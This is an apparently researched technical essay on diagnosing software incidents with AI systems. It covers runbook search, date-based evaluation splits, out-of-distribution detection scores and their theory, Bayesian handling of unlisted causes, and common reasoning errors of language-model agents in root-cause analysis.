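Even a current runbook is useful only if someone can find it. *TSG Suggester* (Pan, Ravva and colleagues, 2026) tested search methods on 314 Microsoft incidents, each with a guide that an engineer had used to resolve it. The best method ranked that guide first in 54.78% of cases and among the top five in 82.48%. Search is hard partly because guides describe solutions while new incident reports describe symptoms, so the two may share few words. Teams also write near-duplicate guides and may update one but not the other. Because a search can miss a guide that exists, finding none is weak evidence that a failure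 is new.

At Meta, every guide that Diviner uses has an owner, a version and a stated scope, and the owner can withdraw the guide if it goes stale. Software also verifies that each check a guide refers to still exists. This catches deleted checks but not checks whose results have changed meaning, so someone who knows the service still has to review the guide.

This upkeep may be worth the effort. Teams that wrote guidance for their own services resolved incidents about 52% faster with Diviner, compared with 0–10% for teams that did not. The comparison is observational, so teams that write good guidance may also differ in other ways.

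### Splitting the record by date

To estimate how well a system will diagnose future incidents, developers usually divide past ones into a training set, which the system can learn from or search, and a test set. Dividing them at random is a mistake because it gives the system information from incidents that happened after the ones it is tested on.

Splitting incidents at random into training and test sets can make a new failure look familiar, which hides the cases that matter most here. If a quarter of incidents went into the test set, it would get five or six occurrences of the network problem that struck 22 times in a week, and the rest would go into the training set. If the first occurrence landed in the test set, the system could diagnose it by matching it to later ones, which the engineers who faced it could not do. A split by date trains on incidents before a cutoff and tests on those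 after it, so a failure that first appeared after the cutoff is still new to the system.

Lyu and colleagues measured the difference on two tasks, predicting computing job failures at Google and disk failures at Backblaze. They used AUROC, a score for how well a model separates failures from non-failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Random split | Split by date |
|---|---|---|
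| Google jobs | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Backblaze disks | 0.99 | 0.91 |

They also tested each case with a model trained on all the data available before it, the most past data a fair test could use. Random splits generally scored even higher, which is strong evidence that their scores relied on data from after the test cases. In another experiment, they held back the second half of the Google data to stand in for real use. A random split overstated one neural network's score on that half by 0.045, while a split by date overstated it by only 0.004.

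These tasks involve predicting failures, not diagnosing them, so the size of the gap may be different for diagnosis. Incident records could well leak more, because repeats come in bursts. Chen and colleagues report that they used 75% of incidents for training and 25% for testing, but not whether they split them by date. RCACopilot's matching formula also doesn't account for which of two incidents came first. If the split was random, the system could have matched incidents to later ones, and its score would overestimate its performance in live use.

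When a team splits alerts by date, it should also keep all the alerts from one outage on the same side of the cutoff, because they tend to have the same outcome. Lines of code added together tend to share an outcome too. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a model that predicts when programmers will remove lines of code. It scored 0.83 when the developers split the lines by file, about 0.75 when they kept lines added together on the same side of the split, and 0.72 when they tested forward in time.

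The paper also recommends testing at several cutoffs and reporting the spread of results. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues did split by date, but they tested on only the latest 1,000 of 101,308 incidents. At the average rate in their data, those incidents cover about six days, so an unusual week could distort the result.

The text of an incident record can leak the answer even when the dates are right. Engineers often edit a report after they find the cause, so its summary may contain facts that nobody knew when the alert arrived. For tests on past incidents, Diviner uses a copy of the record from before the incident and withholds the later review. Tran and colleagues removed summary sentences that revealed the cause or the repair.

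Neither precaution removes what a language model learned in training. If a company published its review of an outage before the model's training data ended, the answer may be in that data. Testing on incidents that happened after that date avoids the problem. Testing on private incidents makes it less likely, but the operator can't inspect the training data to confirm that they are absent.

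## Scoring how unfamiliar an incident looks

A team can count how many past failures were new because it knows what caused each one. When an alert arrives, nobody knows the cause yet, so a detector has to estimate how familiar the incident is from the telemetry. Most detectors reduce the telemetry to a single score and flag the incident as unfamiliar if the score crosses a threshold.

### From telemetry to a vector

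The first step is to turn the incident into a vector, a list of numbers with a fixed length. The simplest vector is a list of measurements, such as crashes per minute, failed writes and free disk space. Logs and other text need an embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into similar vectors. The detector can then measure how far apart two incidents are.

The choice of embedding model can matter a lot. RCACopilot uses FastText, a small model that Chen and colleagues trained on the email service's own incidents. When they replaced it with a GPT embedding model, RCACopilot's diagnosis score fell from 0.766 to 0.257. The experiment didn't test the detection of new failures, but a detector that compares distances between embeddings also depends on the embedding model.

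A neural-network classifier transforms the telemetry in stages. The second-to-last stage outputs a vector of numbers called features, and the last stage turns the features into one raw score, or logit, for each label. Some detectors use the logits and others use the features.

### Four common scores

Maximum softmax probability is the simplest score based on logits. The softmax function converts the logits *f*₁ to *f*ₖ into probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is the largest of them:

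MSP = max(e^*f*₁, …, e^*f*ₖ) / (e^*f*₁ + … + e^*f*ₖ)

If the classifier's highest label probability is low, the incident may be unfamiliar. This score assumes that the classifier will spread probability across several labels when none of them fits, and it can be wrong in both directions. A stuck mail queue might get 50% for each of two causes that the archive has recorded many times, so it would look unfamiliar when it isn't. An attack that crashes processes might get 99% for "full disk", so it would look familiar even if the archive contained nothing like it.

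The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, write it so that a high value means familiar:

energy = *T* × log(e^(*f*₁/*T*) + … + e^(*f*ₖ/*T*))

*T* is a setting called temperature. The table shows two invented incidents, with *T* set to 1 and logits for "full disk", "expired certificate" and "no free ports".

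| Logits | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 1 | 0.987 | 6.01 |
| 2, −3, −3 | 0.987 | 2.01 |

The softmax probabilities are identical because the differences between the logits are the same in both incidents. Only the energy score shows that the second incident gave the classifier much weaker evidence for every label. The score relies on familiar incidents producing larger logits than unfamiliar ones, so it does not work if a new kind of failure has the symptoms that the classifier associates with a full disk. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a weakness of all scores that use only logits, since they cannot detect an unfamiliar input with confident logits.

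Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. For each known failure type *c*, the detector calculates the average feature vector *μ*_c. It also calculates a covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new incident with features *z*, the score is the distance to the closest type:

distance = min over *c* of (*z* − *μ*_c)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*_c)

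If the features vary independently, this amounts to dividing each difference by that feature's usual spread, squaring the results and adding them up. Suppose one feature usually varies by 10 and another by 1. A difference of 10 in the first feature adds only 1 to the distance, but the same difference in the second adds 100.

This score assumes that each failure type forms one oval cloud of points and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein found in *Mahalanobis++* that real features often violate this assumption severely, and that rescaling every feature vector to the same length helps. Rescaling may not help if one failure type forms two separate clouds. For example, full disks on mail servers and on database servers might look different. Their average would then fall in the empty space between the two clouds, and a new type of failure that landed there would look more familiar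 than a real full disk.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids assumptions about shape. The detector finds the *k*-th closest incident in its record, *z*₍ₖ₎, and measures how far away it is:

distance = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

This works only if the record holds at least *k* examples of each known failure and if incidents with similar vectors tend to have similar causes. The email service's record for the year includes only two incidents caused by full disks. If a third disk filled up and *k* were 5, at least three of the five nearest incidents would be other kinds of failure, so the new incident could look unfamiliar. Setting *k* to 1 would fix that, but then a new failure could look familiar because its vector was close to that of a single odd incident.

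A score may also stop working when a team changes the model. In *CORE*'s benchmarks, scores based on logits gave the most consistent results across network designs, while scores based on features varied the most.

### Open-set recognition

In open-set recognition, a system must classify inputs from known classes and reject inputs that belong to none of them. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats open-set recognition and OOD detection as the two largest branches of research on the same problem. An early method, OpenMax, compares an input's activations in the network with the typical activations for each known class to estimate the probability that the input belongs to an unknown class.

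Li, Atoui and Li tested this approach on industrial processes in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025). Their main experiment used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that runs in several operating modes, such as different production rates. They trained a classifier on normal operation and 12 faults, then tested it on those conditions and one fault left out of the training data. They ran 18 tests, one for each combination of six pairs of operating modes and three unseen faults.

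Their method deals with separate clouds. It trains a network to recognise the known conditions, then splits each condition's examples into clusters, one for each operating mode. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from each example to the centre of its cluster and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. The system uses this distribution to convert a new example's distance into the probability that the example is unknown, and rejects the example if that probability passes a threshold.

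The table compares the method with three older ones. Accuracy counts both the known conditions a system named correctly and the unknown faults it rejected. The ViM method combines features and logits.

| Test | MSP | OpenMax | ViM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chemical plant | 82.86% | 73.15% | 73.87% | 98.03% |
| Simulated reactor | 57.73% | 70.73% | 65.22% | 98.24% |
| Real test rig | 22.78% | 47.76% | 99.46% | 99.69% |

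The most dangerous error is accepting an unknown fault as a known condition, and overall accuracy doesn't show how often this happens. In the chemical plant, the older methods made this error on more than half of the unknown fault samples, while the new method made it on 1.28%. All the methods wrongly rejected only 1–2% of known samples, so the new method didn't improve by rejecting more samples of every kind.

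The older methods' accuracy depended heavily on which fault was unseen. Maximum softmax probability averaged about 94% accuracy when the unseen fault was the loss of a feed into the plant, but about 72% when it was fault 20, whose cause the benchmark leaves unspecified. A team that tested a detector on just one held-out failure could easily misjudge it. When the new method used one cluster per condition, its average fell to 89.94%, and its worst result was 56.52%.

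These figures probably overstate how well the method would work for a software service. A plant has a fixed set of sensors that report at regular intervals, which gives many examples of each fault. An incident record may hold only two examples of a failure. The plant also ran in the same operating modes during training and testing, but a software service can change with every release. Splitting a failure type into clusters could still help a team whose full disks look different on different kinds of server.

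Another idea from industry needs only a record with broad and narrow labels. In *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels*, Sergin, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on a hierarchy of defects in hot-rolled steel, where one broad category can contain several narrow types. They scored new images partly by how well the predictions fitted the hierarchy, which improved the detection of unseen defects. In an incident record, a prediction split between "disk full because of a broken clean-up job" and "disk full because of a surge of mail" would still agree on the broad label. A split between a full disk and an expired certificate would suggest more strongly that the incident is unfamiliar.

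### How RCACopilot handles unseen incidents

RCACopilot could recognise a new failure at three stages, one of which comes before the language model is involved. In Chen and colleagues' example handler for messages stuck in the delivery queue, a step named "Known issue?" checks the alert's messages against a database and, if it finds a match, goes directly to a suggested mitigation. This check is quick, but a different failure that produced the same alert messages would also match.

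The next stage searches for similar past incidents and scores each one by multiplying 1/(1 + distance) by e^(−0.3 × the gap in days). This formula is useful for choosing precedents but would make a poor novelty score.

| Past incident | Distance | Age | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the new one | 0 | 10 days | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Only loosely similar | 4 | Same day | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 |

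A detector that flagged every incident whose best match scored below 0.1 would flag an exact repeat and pass a weak match. A detector should therefore use the distance alone.

The search also returns its five matches however distant they are, so the language model at the last stage has to decide whether any of them fits. In its prompt, "Unseen incident" is the first option, ahead of the matches, and the model is instructed to choose it if none does.

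The published prompt doesn't include the distances, so it gives the model no way to distinguish a near-identical incident from the closest of several poor matches. The model also works from short summaries, which may omit the one detail that distinguishes two failures.

The paper offers little evidence of how well the option works. It describes one success, a full disk that RCACopilot labelled "I/O Bottleneck", and a strict comparison with the engineers' label would count even that as an error. It doesn't report how many new incidents the model recognised as unseen or how many familiar ones it wrongly called unseen. The overall score of 0.766 doesn't show either number because it combines familiar and new incidents.

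The researchers ran each experiment three times, and the overall score stayed above 0.70. The model could still have called the same incident unseen in one run and familiar in the next. Newer models may well use the "unseen" option better than GPT-4 did, but a team would have to measure this on its own incidents.

### What a threshold lets through

A common way to set a threshold is to score past incidents known to be familiar and choose the value that classifies 95% of them as familiar. The share of new failures that the detector catches then depends on how much their scores differ from those of familiar incidents.

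Suppose 250 of the next 1,000 incidents are new, about the same share as in the email service's records. The detector passes 95% of the familiar incidents and catches 60% of the new ones.

| | Flagged | Passed as familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Familiar | about 38 | about 712 | 750 |
| Total | about 188 | about 812 | 1,000 |

The flags are useful, since 80% of them are correct. But 100 new failures are not flagged, and they make up 12% of all unflagged incidents. If an agent could repair unflagged incidents without asking anyone, about one in eight of its repairs would be for a failure it had never seen.

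The result also depends on the share of incidents that are new. If only 50 of the 1,000 incidents were new, the same detector would raise about 78 flags, and only 39% of them would be correct. Engineers might start to ignore the flags, although just 2% of the unflagged incidents would be new. A team should therefore recalculate both percentages when its share of new incidents changes.

Ma, Zou and Liu write in *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers have paid more attention to scores than to the rules for acting on them. Their rule processes cases as they arrive and keeps the expected share of false flags below a level chosen in advance. That would help keep engineers from ignoring flags, but it doesn't limit how many new failures go unflagged.

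The 60% catch rate is an average, and the rate may vary widely between kinds of failure. If 150 of the new failures were obviously strange and 100 were look-alikes, the detector could catch 90% of the strange ones and only 15% of the look-alikes and average 60%. It would then miss 85 look-alikes, which are the failures most likely to mislead an agent.

### Why look-alikes are harder to detect

Research on images gives good reason to expect such a gap. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, separates near-OOD images, which show new kinds of object in a familiar style, from far-OOD images, which also differ obviously in style. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reported that every detector it tested scored significantly lower on specially generated near-OOD images than on the usual test sets.

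The gap remains in recent work. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model that relates images to text. The table gives the method's AUROC on four sets of unfamiliar images.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Kind | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO | Near | 0.84 |
| ImageNet | Textures | Far | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Far | 0.9997 |

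Despite an AUROC of 0.84, the method missed 61% of the near images and 18% of the far ones on ImageNet, with a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images. If the detector in the example missed new failures at the near rate, it would catch about 98 of the 250 instead of 150.

Improvements on far-OOD cases don't necessarily carry over to near-OOD ones. *OODD* (2025) reports a method that scored an AUROC of 0.94 on far-OOD images, against 0.82 for the next-best method, when CIFAR-100 was the familiar set. On near-OOD images its results were only comparable with those of other methods, and the paper notes that the scores of near-OOD and familiar images overlap considerably. A vendor could therefore report a large average improvement for a detector that is hardly any better at recognising unfamiliar cases that resemble familiar ones.

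Even near-OOD tests may be too easy. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proposes "adjacent" tests, in which familiar and new cases share as many features as possible, such as the same face with a different expression. It argues that existing benchmarks don't give enough assurance of safety when cases overlap this much. A reasonable equivalent in production is two incidents with the same crashes on the same servers but different causes. A detector can't separate two failures that look the same in the data it receives, so the difficulty carries over to incidents, although the percentages from image tests don't.

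### When detection can be learned

Fang and colleagues made this point mathematically. They study detectors that train only on familiar cases, and they call detection learnable if some method gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error as the familiar data grow. The method has to work for every combination of familiar and new cases under consideration. One necessary condition is

best error on a mix = (1 − *α*) × best error on familiar cases + *α* × best error on new cases

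where *α* is the weight given to new cases. A detector that passes everything makes no errors on familiar cases, and one that flags everything makes none on new cases, so the right-hand side can be zero. Now suppose the detector sees only the length of a mail queue, and both an old fault and a new one can produce a queue of 5,000 messages. It has to either pass that length or flag it, and both choices are sometimes wrong. The left-hand side is then above zero, the condition fails, and adding more familiar incidents to the record can't help.

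Detecting new incidents can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. A finite record of incidents leaves gaps, and familiar data alone can't show whether the next case in a gap will be familiar or new. Fang and colleagues prove that a suitable model can learn to detect new cases if a minimum distance separates all of them from all familiar ones. Nearest-neighbour detectors can succeed under this condition if the possible inputs also lie within a closed, bounded region. But near-OOD cases may overlap with familiar ones, and the researchers leave open the theory of when near-OOD detection is feasible.

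Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that such results are too pessimistic, because detectors work reasonably well in practice. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed can vary from case to case, without a fixed limit. Under this definition, detection is learnable if every new failure is more than some distance *τ* from every familiar one. A detector can then pass as familiar anything within *τ* of a recorded incident. It never passes a new failure, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the record grows.

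They prove a similar result for cases that don't overlap and whose frequency varies smoothly from one region to the next. But they show that a lack of overlap isn't enough by itself, even under the relaxed definition. The theory therefore supports detectors for failures that look clearly different, but gives much less support for detecting look-alikes, where the gap may be tiny or absent. An operations team also doesn't know the value of *τ*, and a software release can move familiar incidents to a part of the space where the record has no incidents.

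The overlap between two failures depends on what the detector measures, though, so gathering more evidence can separate failures that no formula could tell apart from queue length alone.

### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that neither logit scores nor feature scores measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A logit score measures whether a classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and a feature score measures whether the input's features are far from those in training. They published a version of the argument as a position paper, *Position* (2025), but they support it with many experiments.

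In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The training task didn't require the features that separate dogs from cats, so the two animals overlapped almost completely in the network's features. Mahalanobis distance scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A classifier trained to tell full disks from expired certificates may likewise have no feature that separates a full disk from an attack.

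Logit scores did badly in a larger-scale test. Across 14 image models, with thresholds set to pass 95% of familiar images, logit scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. The only language test used BART, an older language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Logit scores from BART missed more than 90% of the sentence pairs from two other data sets.

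The researchers also tested the usual replies, that some addition to the basic method would solve the problem.

| Proposed fix | What they found |
|---|---|
| Combine logits and features | Helped with some models and data sets but not others |
| Train the model to be unsure about sample outliers | Improved most detection tests, but cut accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar objects |
| Add an "unseen" label in training | Worked only for new cases similar to the examples given for that label |
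| Measure the model's uncertainty about its own parameters | Became less useful as familiar data increased |
| Use larger models and more data | Improved slowly; the largest model still had over 5% error that no score using its features could remove |
| Model how common each input is | Better models of familiar data were not reliably better detectors |

In the experiment with an "unseen" label, the familiar classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the training examples for "unseen" were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as unseen but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. A team that trains an incident classifier's "unseen" label on last year's strange failures could have the same trouble with new failures that resemble familiar ones. The experiment doesn't show whether RCACopilot's "unseen" option works, because a language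 model chooses that option from a prompt without training on examples of unseen incidents.

The result for sample outliers also suggests that training a model to be unsure about anything unusual can make it worse at recognising familiar faults that look different. For example, a good system should still recognise a full disk after a software update rewords its disk errors. A team therefore has to decide which changes it wants the system to handle and which it wants flagged.

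The last fix in the table fails for a more basic reason. Data from familiar incidents show which values are rare, but not which values new failures tend to produce. Suppose a measurement averages 0 in familiar incidents and 2 in new ones, with the same spread in both. A perfect model of the familiar incidents would rate −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although 2 is far more likely to come from a new failure.

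The industrial results partly counter this argument. Li, Atoui and Li trained their network only on known conditions, and its features still separated nearly all the unknown faults. Features learned for one purpose can evidently contain enough information for another, at least when the unknown faults leave a distinct trace in the sensors. But ViM's results in the same study support the argument. It scored 99.46% on the test rig and 73.87% on the chemical plant, so success on one system was a poor guide to success on the other. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties, which would explain both results.

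Li, Lu and colleagues also accept that training on many classes generally improves detection. Their argument is a strong reason not to treat any score as a guarantee, but scores are still useful. In the example of 1,000 incidents, the detector would flag 150 new failures for extra attention along with about 38 false alarms, a tradeoff most teams would probably accept. But they would be wrong to let an agent repair the other 812 without further checks just because the detector had passed them.

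## Separating failures that look alike but have different causes

When two causes leave identical records, no similarity score can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires a further observation whose result depends on which cause is at work.

### "No such host"

An incident in Microsoft's email service, described by Chen and colleagues, shows how one extra observation can change a diagnosis. Mailbox servers in this service connect through a front-door server to send mail to outside recipients. A monitor raised an alert because connections to a front-door server were failing, but the alert did not include the cause. The log of the failed tests showed the error "No such host is known", which normally means that a computer looked up a machine's name and found no address for it. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into addresses, so an engineer who read this log would suspect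 a DNS fault.

The machine had run out of ports for UDP, the protocol that most DNS lookups use. Each lookup needs a free port to send its question from, and without one it fails even if the DNS servers are working. The error log and the stack trace, a list of the steps the program was carrying out when it failed, fitted both a DNS server failure and a lack of ports. The count of open sockets, the connection points that occupy ports, fitted only a lack of ports. The machine had 15,276 UDP sockets open, of which one process held 14,923 and the next largest user held 15.

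Chen and colleagues use this case to argue that one data source is often not enough for a diagnosis. But the number of sources matters less than whether they help distinguish the possible causes. The stack trace was a second source, and it gave no evidence about whether the cause was a DNS fault or a shortage of ports.

A system can also collect the right observation and then lose it in a summary. When a language model condensed these data for RCACopilot, its summary kept the total number of sockets and noted that one process used most of them. It left out the figure of 14,923 and suggested that the problem was in the mail connection. Someone who didn't know the normal socket count could easily have missed the clue.

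Port exhaustion occurred 27 times in the year, so the risk eventually reverses, and a real DNS fault could be mistaken for port exhaustion. The DNS fault could make the same connection test fail with the same error, and the closest matches in the archive would be cases of port exhaustion.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows why the error message can't settle the matter:

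odds after = odds before × P(symptoms | DNS fault) / P(symptoms | port exhaustion)

The likelihood P(symptoms | DNS fault) is the probability of these symptoms if a DNS fault is the cause. If both causes produce the symptoms equally often, the ratio of their likelihoods is 1 and the odds don't change. A useful check has a result that is likely under one cause and unlikely under the other.

### A worked example with an unlisted cause

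The following example uses invented numbers. An agent investigating "no such host" errors considers a DNS fault, port exhaustion and an "unlisted cause", which covers everything else. It queries the DNS servers from another machine and gets correct answers. It then counts the sockets on the affected machine and finds a normal number. The prior is the probability of each cause before these two checks.

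| | DNS fault | Port exhaustion | Unlisted cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood that the DNS servers answer correctly | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood of a normal socket count | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Product of the three | 0.0285 | 0.0057 | 0.064 |
| Result without the unlisted option | 83% | 17% | – |
| Result with it | 29% | 6% | 65% |

Each result is a cause's product divided by the sum of the products for all the causes under consideration.

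Without the unlisted option, the agent's confidence in a DNS fault rises from 67% to 83%, although the only direct test of DNS found nothing wrong. The first check raises the probability of port exhaustion to 90%. The second check makes port exhaustion very unlikely, so most of the probability moves back to DNS. The agent favors DNS despite the poor fit with the evidence because port exhaustion, the only alternative, fits even worse.

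The sum of the products can reveal this. With only two causes on the list, and their priors scaled up to add to 1, this pair of results had a probability of 3.8%. A low figure suggests that the list is incomplete but doesn't prove it, because any particular long series of results is improbable. A team should therefore compare the figure with those from past incidents that it diagnosed correctly using the same checks.

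If the agent puts a 65% probability on an unlisted cause, it has reason to leave the DNS servers alone and widen the search, though it doesn't yet know what to repair. For example, a new firewall rule might be blocking lookups from this one machine. Once someone thinks of that cause, the agent can add it to the list with its own likelihoods and look for a check that would confirm it or rule it out.

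### Setting a likelihood for a cause nobody has described

An engineer can estimate the likelihoods for a DNS fault from knowledge of how DNS works, but has no known mechanism to reason from when the cause is unlisted. RCACopilot's "Unseen incident" option uses no probabilities.

A team can estimate both probabilities from its own incident history. For the likelihood, it can look at what the same checks showed in past incidents whose causes were new at the time. If the DNS servers answered correctly in 40 of 50 such incidents, the likelihood is 0.8. For the prior, it can use the share of incidents with this alert that turned out to have a new cause. Across all alerts in the email service, that share was about 25%, compared with 10% in the example.

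This method assumes that future surprises will affect the checks roughly as past ones did, which may be wrong. The counts will also often be small. A common precaution is to add one imaginary case of each result, so that five normal results out of five give a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86, instead of 1. With no history, a team could use 0.5 for each result of a yes-or-no check. The choice affects the outcome, as the same example shows with different settings.

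| Setting for the unlisted cause | DNS fault | Unlisted cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.1, likelihoods 0.8 (as above) | 29% | 65% |
| Prior 0.1, likelihoods 0.5 | 48% | 42% |
| Prior 0.25, likelihoods 0.8 | 13% | 85% |
| Prior 0.01, likelihoods 0.8 | 71% | 15% |

The leading cause changes with the settings, so nobody should take the 65% literally. Still, the DNS fault's probability in every row is lower than the 83% it has when the unlisted option is left out. Leaving that option out amounts to giving it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. A sensible agent would try several settings and, if the leading cause changed, look for another check before recommending a repair.

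A team can also be too generous to the unlisted cause. Under each cause, the likelihoods of a check's possible results must add to 1, so an unlisted cause that gets 0.8 for correct DNS answers gets only 0.2 for wrong or missing ones. If the DNS servers had failed the test and the socket count had been normal, the DNS fault would have reached 97% and the unlisted cause 3%. Someone who waits for each result and then decides that "something else" would explain it well breaks this rule, and the unlisted cause will look most probable far too often. The team should therefore set the likelihoods before the agent runs the checks.

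Multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 also assumes that the two checks are independent when the cause is unlisted, which is doubtful because unlisted cases are a mixture of many different causes. If each check comes out normal in 80% of unlisted cases, both could come out normal in 60% to 80% of them. Here that would only put the probability of an unlisted cause between 64% and 70%, but with ten checks the error could become large.

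### Which reasoning failures go with wrong diagnoses

Language models usually weigh possible causes in words, and they can go wrong at any step of this reasoning. To find out how, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues at the University of Waterloo ran 48,000 diagnoses with six models (*Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, 2026). In each run, a model received the alerts from a single fault and had to rank three possible causes. In some runs the model got all the information at once, and in others it could use tools to explore a map of the system.

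The table gives results for Qwen 3 (32B), the most accurate model. A correct answer had to name both the faulty component and the type of fault.

| | MicroSS system | Online Boutique system |
|---|---|---|
| Components and hosts in the map | 24 | 60 |
| Types of fault | 5 | 15 |
| First answer correct | 31% | 3.5% |
| One of three answers correct | 36% | 8.8% |
| One of three correct by random guessing | 6% | 0.4% |

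These are the model's best scores across the different ways of working. The tools helped it on Online Boutique but not on MicroSS.

More data didn't always help either. Withholding metrics typically cut the models' accuracy in locating the fault by 7 to 15 percentage points, and withholding logs made them worse at naming its type. But withholding traces often improved the overall diagnosis. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models focused on calls between services while ignoring other connections, such as two services running on the same machine.

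Riddell and colleagues identified 16 types of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in the records of 3,073 runs. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 30 of these runs, with close agreement. Four types most clearly predicted a wrong diagnosis. The examples in the table are invented and use the port-exhaustion incident.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Settling on one cause early and neglecting others | Deciding on a DNS fault from the error message and never counting sockets |
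| Stalling | Repeating plans or arguments without progress | Reading the same failed lookups again and again |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | Picking evidence without a systematic order of priority | Reading a few log lines and skipping the machine's metrics |
| Failure to update | Keeping a claim that later evidence contradicts | Still blaming DNS after the servers answer correctly |

Runs with one of these failures had a rate of correct diagnosis at least 15 percentage points lower than runs without it, a relative drop of at least 45%. This is an association, and a difficult incident could cause both the stalling and the wrong answer. Preventing the stalling might therefore improve diagnosis less than these figures suggest.

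The accuracy figures are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The researchers tested only open models, the largest with 104 billion parameters, because they think companies should run such systems in-house for privacy and security. They also simplified the task by using software to reduce the telemetry to alerts beforehand, building the map by hand, and including only one fault in each case. The types of failure remain more relevant than the scores, since later work found several of them in stronger models.

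### Blaming the loudest symptom

One of the 16 failures was blaming the component that reports a symptom for causing it. The Waterloo runs with this failure were correct more often than runs without it. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their scoring, which counted a run as having the failure if any of its three answers made the mistake, and as correct if any answer was right. Their study therefore can't show how much harm the mistake does.

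*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from 5,000 agent runs on faults in a test application. Using the same agent design, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the faulty service in 90.0% of 500 cases and Qwen3.5-Plus in 79.2%. The task was easier than Waterloo's because the agent didn't have to name the type of fault. Among the wrong diagnoses, 42.0% of Sonnet's and 32.7% of Qwen's blamed a service with conspicuous symptoms when the fault was in one with less obvious symptoms. Anchoring appeared in 28.0% of Sonnet's wrong diagnoses and 34.6% of Qwen's. In one incident from another data set, a disk fault on a storage machine slowed the services that depended on it. An agent blamed an advertising service that was always producing errors, and never examined the storage machines.

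Sonnet's wrong diagnoses took more rounds of queries than its correct ones, an average of 38.2 against 30.5, and Qwen showed the same pattern. The choice of query seems to have mattered more than the number. Sonnet checked the metrics of a specific named resource, such as a socket count, in 82.8% of its runs, and Qwen did so in 16.6%. On resource faults, Sonnet was right 94% of the time and Qwen 75%, a much larger gap than on network faults, where they were right 89% and 82% of the time. The two models differ in many other ways, so these checks can't explain the whole gap in accuracy.

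An agent can also name the right cause without having ruled out other causes. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) records the evidence needed for each diagnosis. In one case, a currency service has an empty list of servers to send requests to because it accepts only servers labeled "env=production" and its own servers lack that label. A crash could also have emptied the list, so to confirm the label mismatch, an agent has to read both the service's requirement and the servers' labels.

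GPT-5 gave the correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of cases on one test application and 29.4% on the other. In 73 of 100 such runs examined across three models, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message or event without tracing it to its source. In 22, its evidence couldn't rule out other causes. These agents got full marks for accuracy, but they would probably have given the same answer to a different failure that produced the same log message.

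The hardest faults in this benchmark had different mechanisms but caused similar performance problems. On one application, GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of easy faults, 89% of medium ones and none of the hard ones. The best of the 11 models diagnosed 29% of the hard ones. In these hard cases, the servers could look healthy and the fault left no explicit clue, so the low scores may partly reflect how little the available data separated the causes. Newer models may well do better, but only if the data differ from one cause to another.

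An older paper, *AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It gave GPT-4 records of invented failures in teams of AI agents. In one, a programming agent typed "=" where it needed "==", and the program failed two steps later. GPT-4 blamed the later step, where the error appeared.

### Correlation and causation in Claude's diagnoses

Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, uses Claude to investigate Claude's own outages. Palcuie's *Can Claude Fix Itself?* describes a mistake that Claude makes repeatedly. Claude's servers keep intermediate results in a KV cache so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text for every new word. If they lose the cache, they must reprocess many prompts at once. On the graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together.

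Every time Palcuie asked about such a graph, Claude answered that more requests had arrived and that the service needed more servers. Requests had risen, but the lost cache had caused the rise. Palcuie corrected this six or seven times. He says a note in Claude's standing instructions fixes this case, but Claude still confuses correlation with causation in others. He also says that new colleagues readily accept the capacity explanation, and that experienced engineers also struggle with causation and are quick to blame the latest software release.

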